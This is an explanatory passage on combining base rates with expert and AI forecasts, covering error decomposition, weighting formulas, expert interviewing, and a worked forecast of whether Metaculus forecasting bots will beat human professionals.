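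The XPT's participants seem to have thought along these lines. When Hadshar and the institute's researchers asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They differed more over how to divide a hypothetical $50 billion budget that started from nothing. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that budget to nuclear risk, which they considered almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

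## Combining base rates and expert judgement in one forecast

How far to move from a base rate toward an expert's forecast depends on the kind of mistakes the expert makes. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts. *Bias* is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. *Missing information* is relevant evidence that the forecaster hasn't used. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as shifts in response to irrelevant news.

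### When an expert beats the base rate

Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the chance of two heads. The base rate is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. A biased forecaster who sees neither toss and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time always says 36%.

A noisy forecaster hears the results of two tosses without knowing that one of them comes from an unrelated coin. This person says 100% after hearing "two heads" and 0% otherwise. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

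| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0.125 |
| Sees nothing, biased | 0.200 |
| Hears one real and one irrelevant toss | 0.250 |

The noisy forecaster knows as much as the one who sees the first toss, but does worse than someone who knows nothing and always forecasts 25%.

The example leads to a simple rule. Let information be the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, meaning how strongly they rise and fall together, and let noise be the rest of the forecasts' variance. Then:

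Expected Brier score = base-rate score + bias² + noise − information

An expert's number is therefore better than the base rate when:

Information > bias² + noise

For the noisy forecaster, information is 0.0625 and noise is 0.125, so the base rate wins.

An expert who scores worse than the base rate, as the noisy forecaster does, can still improve the forecast when the two are combined. If the forecaster has no bias, the best weight to give them is information / (information + noise), which is one third here, and the base rate gets the rest. The combined forecast is then 50% when the noisy forecaster says 100%, and 17% when they say 0%. These match the true chances in the two situations and bring the average score down to 0.167.

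The full model applies the same ideas to a hidden scale rather than directly to probabilities. Satopää and colleagues fitted it to forecasts from the IARPA tournament, made 30 days before each question resolved. On a scale where 1 means knowing everything, superforecasters had 0.60 of the information and untrained individuals had 0.32. The difference in noise was larger, with 0.28 for superforecasters and 1.02 for untrained individuals.

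About a fifth of the questions ended in a change from the status quo. A forecaster who always gave that frequency as the probability of change would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained individuals' 0.19 but much worse than the superforecasters' 0.08. The untrained forecasters had information, but the noise and bias in their forecasts outweighed it.

Removing all noise would have eliminated about half of the typical group's error. Removing bias would have eliminated about a quarter, and so would filling in the missing information. Even training meant to correct biases worked mainly by reducing noise.

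These proportions may not hold for AI experts. IARPA deliberately chose varied questions on which specialist knowledge would count for little, so information probably matters more when an AI researcher forecasts AI. Bias may matter more too, since most groups have underestimated scores on AI tests. The noise term could also include patterns that the model missed, although Satopää and colleagues checked for this with simulated data.

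### Two combining formulas

For a quantity, the standard method is a *precision-weighted average*, which gives more weight to forecasts with smaller errors. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two forecasts and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard errors:

Combined forecast = (*m*₁/*s*₁² + *m*₂/*s*₂²) / (1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²)

If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the result is 1 / √(1/*s*₁² + 1/*s*₂²).

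For example, LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips robotaxis would provide in 2027. Annual doubling gives 2.2%, and the median expert said 7.3%. Because the share grows by multiplication, it makes sense to average the logarithms of the two forecasts. If the doubling forecast is typically off by a factor of two and the experts by a factor of three, the doubling forecast gets 72% of the weight and the combined forecast is 3.1%. If the two are equally reliable, the combined forecast is 4.0%.

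For probabilities, a common method is to average the *log-odds*, where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With weight *w* on the expert:

Combined log-odds = *w* × expert's log-odds + (1 − *w*) × base rate's log-odds

The forecaster then converts the result, *L*, back into a probability with 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*)). For a base rate of 10% and an expert who says 40%, the weight has this effect:

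| Weight on the expert | Average of log-odds | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 15% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 25% |
| 75% | 30% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

The choice of method makes little difference here, but it matters much more for rare events. With equal weights on 0.1% and 10%, the log-odds method gives 1% and a plain average gives 5%. With the log-odds method, a single forecast of 0% also makes the combined forecast 0%, however many people disagree, so it is safer to limit how extreme each forecast can be before averaging.

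### Experts who share sources

Both formulas can make a forecaster overconfident when experts have learned the same things from the same sources. By the formula for correlated questions used earlier for the XPT results, five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as 1.5 independent experts. If each expert is typically off by 10 points, their average is typically off by about 8, compared with about 4.5 if their errors were independent.

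Satopää and colleagues point out that experts can agree because they share information or because they share a misconception. Averaging doesn't remove a shared misconception. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods, such as prediction markets, also reduce bias and make better use of information. Taking the median of several experts' forecasts is still worthwhile, as the XPT showed, but if they all forecast too little progress, the median will also be too low.

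Adding more forecasters can also make a group's forecasts worse. Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs (bots) compete with a team of ten professional human forecasters (Pros). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the ten best bots almost matched the Pros, scoring −0.26, where 0 means a tie. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### What to ask an expert

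An expert's reasons are usually more useful than their forecast alone, because the forecaster can check whether the base rate already includes them. For example, a robotaxi specialist might say that a company has just won approval to operate in three large cities, which is new information if the data don't yet include trips from those cities. If the specialist says only that robotaxis are growing quickly, the doubling forecast already accounts for that growth.

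A good conversation could go in this order:

1. Ask what happens if nothing changes, and how the expert would explain an outcome well above or well below that. Metaculus gives its own bots a similar list, which asks for the status quo outcome, a story that ends in "no" and a story that ends in "yes" before any probability.
2. Ask which facts or causes the past data leave out, and where the expert learned about them.
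3. Ask for a range before a single number, for example a low value and a high value that each have only a 10% chance of being passed. Somebody who names a single number first may just add a little on either side of it.
4. Ask for the central forecast.
5. Ask what news would change the answer, and by how much. An expert who can't think of any probably isn't relying on evidence that will help with this question.

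The expert's range also helps set their weight. For a bell curve, the standard error is the width of the 80% range divided by 2.56. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so it is wise to widen them unless the expert has a record of well-calibrated ranges.

It also helps to keep the two kinds of evidence apart until the end, because that makes it easier to see which evidence changed the forecast. Metaculus reports that the bot that won its tournament in the second quarter of 2025 wrote separate outside-view and inside-view reports before making its final predictions, though one win doesn't prove that the separation helped.

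### Unpublished results and commercial interests

An expert who works at an AI company may have seen results that nobody else has. The forecaster should ask whether the expert has seen the result or only heard about it, who measured it, and whether it would count under the question's rule. If the expert can't reveal the details, a probability without reasons is still useful. A refusal to forecast doesn't show whether the hidden result is good or bad, so it justifies a wider range rather than a higher forecast.

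For an expert with something to sell, the main consideration is how likely the expert would be to make the same statement if it were false:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true / chance of the statement if false)

Suppose the base rate for a breakthrough this year is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A company's employee says that "big results" are coming. If employees say this 90% of the time when a breakthrough is near and 45% of the time when it isn't, the odds double and the probability rises to 18%. Suppose the employee instead gives a specific score that outsiders will soon be able to check. If employees do this 50% of the time when a breakthrough is near and 5% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises from 10% to 53%.

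There are interested parties on both sides of the dispute over whether AI has matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, argues in *Not So Fast* that AI hasn't. Its main objection is that ForecastBench's human forecasts are two years old and come from people working largely alone. The firm's commercial interest hardly matters here, because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also says the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's claim that AI hasn't equalled superforecasters in the firm's work for clients deserves much less weight, because outsiders can't check it and the firm itself calls the sample small.

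In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville says that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. This claim suits Preseen, the company he works with, which makes an AI forecasting system. He also says that AI systems sometimes misapply probability and are overconfident, and this admission is more convincing because it goes against his interest.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. When no independent expert knows enough, a forecaster can reasonably consult experts with opposing interests instead, as long as the forecaster focuses on checkable claims.

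### AI forecasting systems as a cheap extra forecast

An AI forecasting system is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through research and calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a July 2026 test in which a system from the company FutureSearch estimated the probability that respiratory infections in the US would fall by half by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The answer won't be known for years, but the AI forecasts were close to the human one and far cheaper.

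The latest ForecastBench comparison is still from July 2026. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind matched the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which should make the comparison fairer.

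Some of the AI systems' accuracy on market questions may come from the markets. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market forecasts it received, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market's. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten the market price, after allowing for the number tested. When a market exists, looking up its price is free and may give a forecast as good as an AI system's.

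In Metaculus's more recent summer 2026 tournament, the Pros' lead over the ten best bots was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). However, Wilson found that the top four individual forecasters were all Pros. De Neufville reports that on 20 August, bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the separate Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete as individuals. The contest wasn't over, and it has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot.

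*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that experts still consider AI systems worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. AI systems also underestimate AI progress, as people do. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year at only 5%, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

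An AI forecast is therefore a good additional generalist opinion on most subjects. On AI progress, it may share the human forecasters' bias, so it is more useful for collecting facts and past data. Its stated reasons help show how much of the forecast is new. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes the reasoning of three AI systems next to expert and community forecasts, which makes them easier to compare.

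### A worked forecast: will the bots beat the Pros?

Metaculus' tournament repeats every four months, according to its *FutureEval* (2026), so it is a good subject for a live question. One such question is whether the ten best bots will beat the Pros in the next season for which Metaculus publishes the comparison.

The answer is "yes" if Metaculus' main analysis gives the bot team an average head-to-head score above 0. For a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability). A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. The resolution rule refers to "the next season with a comparison" because the published series has no comparison for autumn 2025.

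**Baselines.** These are the scores so far:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The simplest no-change forecast is −0.26, but it relies on one season's result, which is noisy. The published uncertainty implies a standard error of about 1.8 for the spring and 3.2 for the summer. The precision-weighted average of the two seasons' results is −1.0, which is a better estimate of where the bots stand now.

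A linear trend from the second quarter of 2025 adds 6.6 points per season and gives a forecast of +6.3. But trends in this series have been unreliable. Repeating the latest change would have missed the last four results by an average of 14 points, while assuming no change would have missed them by 8. Most of the rise also came in a single jump before spring 2026.

The third baseline is the bots' record of no wins in six seasons. Laplace's rule gives them a 12.5% chance of winning the next season.

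**Expert evidence.** The six scores don't measure how quickly the underlying models are improving. Astral Codex Ten puts the rate at 0.9 points a month, based on a separate Metaculus scale that covers many models. If a point is worth about the same on both scales, this rate adds 3.6 points over four months and gives a forecast of +2.6.

Metaculus found that using a newer model was the best indicator of a bot's performance in the spring tournament, although the effect wasn't statistically significant. Bot makers can switch models during a season, so their bots should improve with new releases. But de Neufville points out that top human forecasters also use AI for research, so better models help them too.

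A standard error of 3 seems reasonable for the no-change forecast of −1.0, because the bots may have improved since the summer. The specialists' forecast of +2.6 gets a standard error of 4, because converting between the scales is uncertain and the Pros may improve too. The formula then gives the no-change forecast 64% of the weight and the specialists' forecast 36%.

The linear trend gets no weight because its record is poor and the specialists' figure already allows for improvement. The 12.5% also gets no weight, because it comes from the same six scores and leaves out how close the last two were. Giving it a 10% weight would lower the final probability from 53% to 48%.

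**Final distribution.** The central forecast is a score of +0.3. Uncertainty about the true gap and the luck of a single season together justify a standard deviation of about 4. The 80% range therefore runs from −4.8 to +5.4, and the chance of a score above 0 is 53%. The weight on the specialists matters quite a lot:

| Weight on the specialists | Central forecast | Chance that the bots win |
|---|---|---|
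| 0% | −1.0 | 40% |
| 36% | +0.3 | 53% |
| 50% | +0.8 | 58% |
| 100% | +2.6 | 74% |

The new superforecaster round on ForecastBench would be the most useful evidence for revising the forecast before the question resolves. The forecast should drop to about 40% if superforecasters clearly beat the best AI systems there, and move most of the way to 74% if the AI systems clearly win. If the next Metaculus score is below about −8 or above +8, the forecast for the season after that needs a new starting point and a wider range.

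### How a combined forecast goes wrong

Ranges are too narrow if results keep falling outside them. About one result in five should fall outside an 80% range, so two or three in the first five are a warning. Competition can encourage such overconfidence. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some superforecasters pushed their probabilities too close to zero shortly before questions resolved. A forecaster who cuts a 5% forecast to 0.5% scores slightly better whenever the event doesn't happen, and these small gains can win a tournament even though the forecasts are less honest.

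Counting the same evidence twice is hard to notice, because each source looks like further confirmation. For example, a forecaster might raise a probability after a company's announcement, again after an expert cites the announcement, and a third time after an AI system cites the expert, although all three increases rest on the same announcement. Writing down the original source of every adjustment makes the repetition obvious. Likewise, a market price and a forecast from a model that copies the market should count as one piece of evidence.

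If a forecaster adjusts only in the direction they favour, nearly all their changes will point the same way. Scott Alexander gives an example on Astral Codex Ten. He asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement had put a great deal of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the systems weren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he admits that he rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his view. He could test his objection by asking whether he would have raised it against a forecast of 60%.

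A forecaster who fails to update will keep missing in the same direction. Someone who expected the bots to score about −20 in spring 2026 would have been wrong by 19 points, which was forgivable. Repeating that forecast for the summer would have been wrong by 20 points and much harder to excuse. De Neufville, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but publicly changed his mind a year later.
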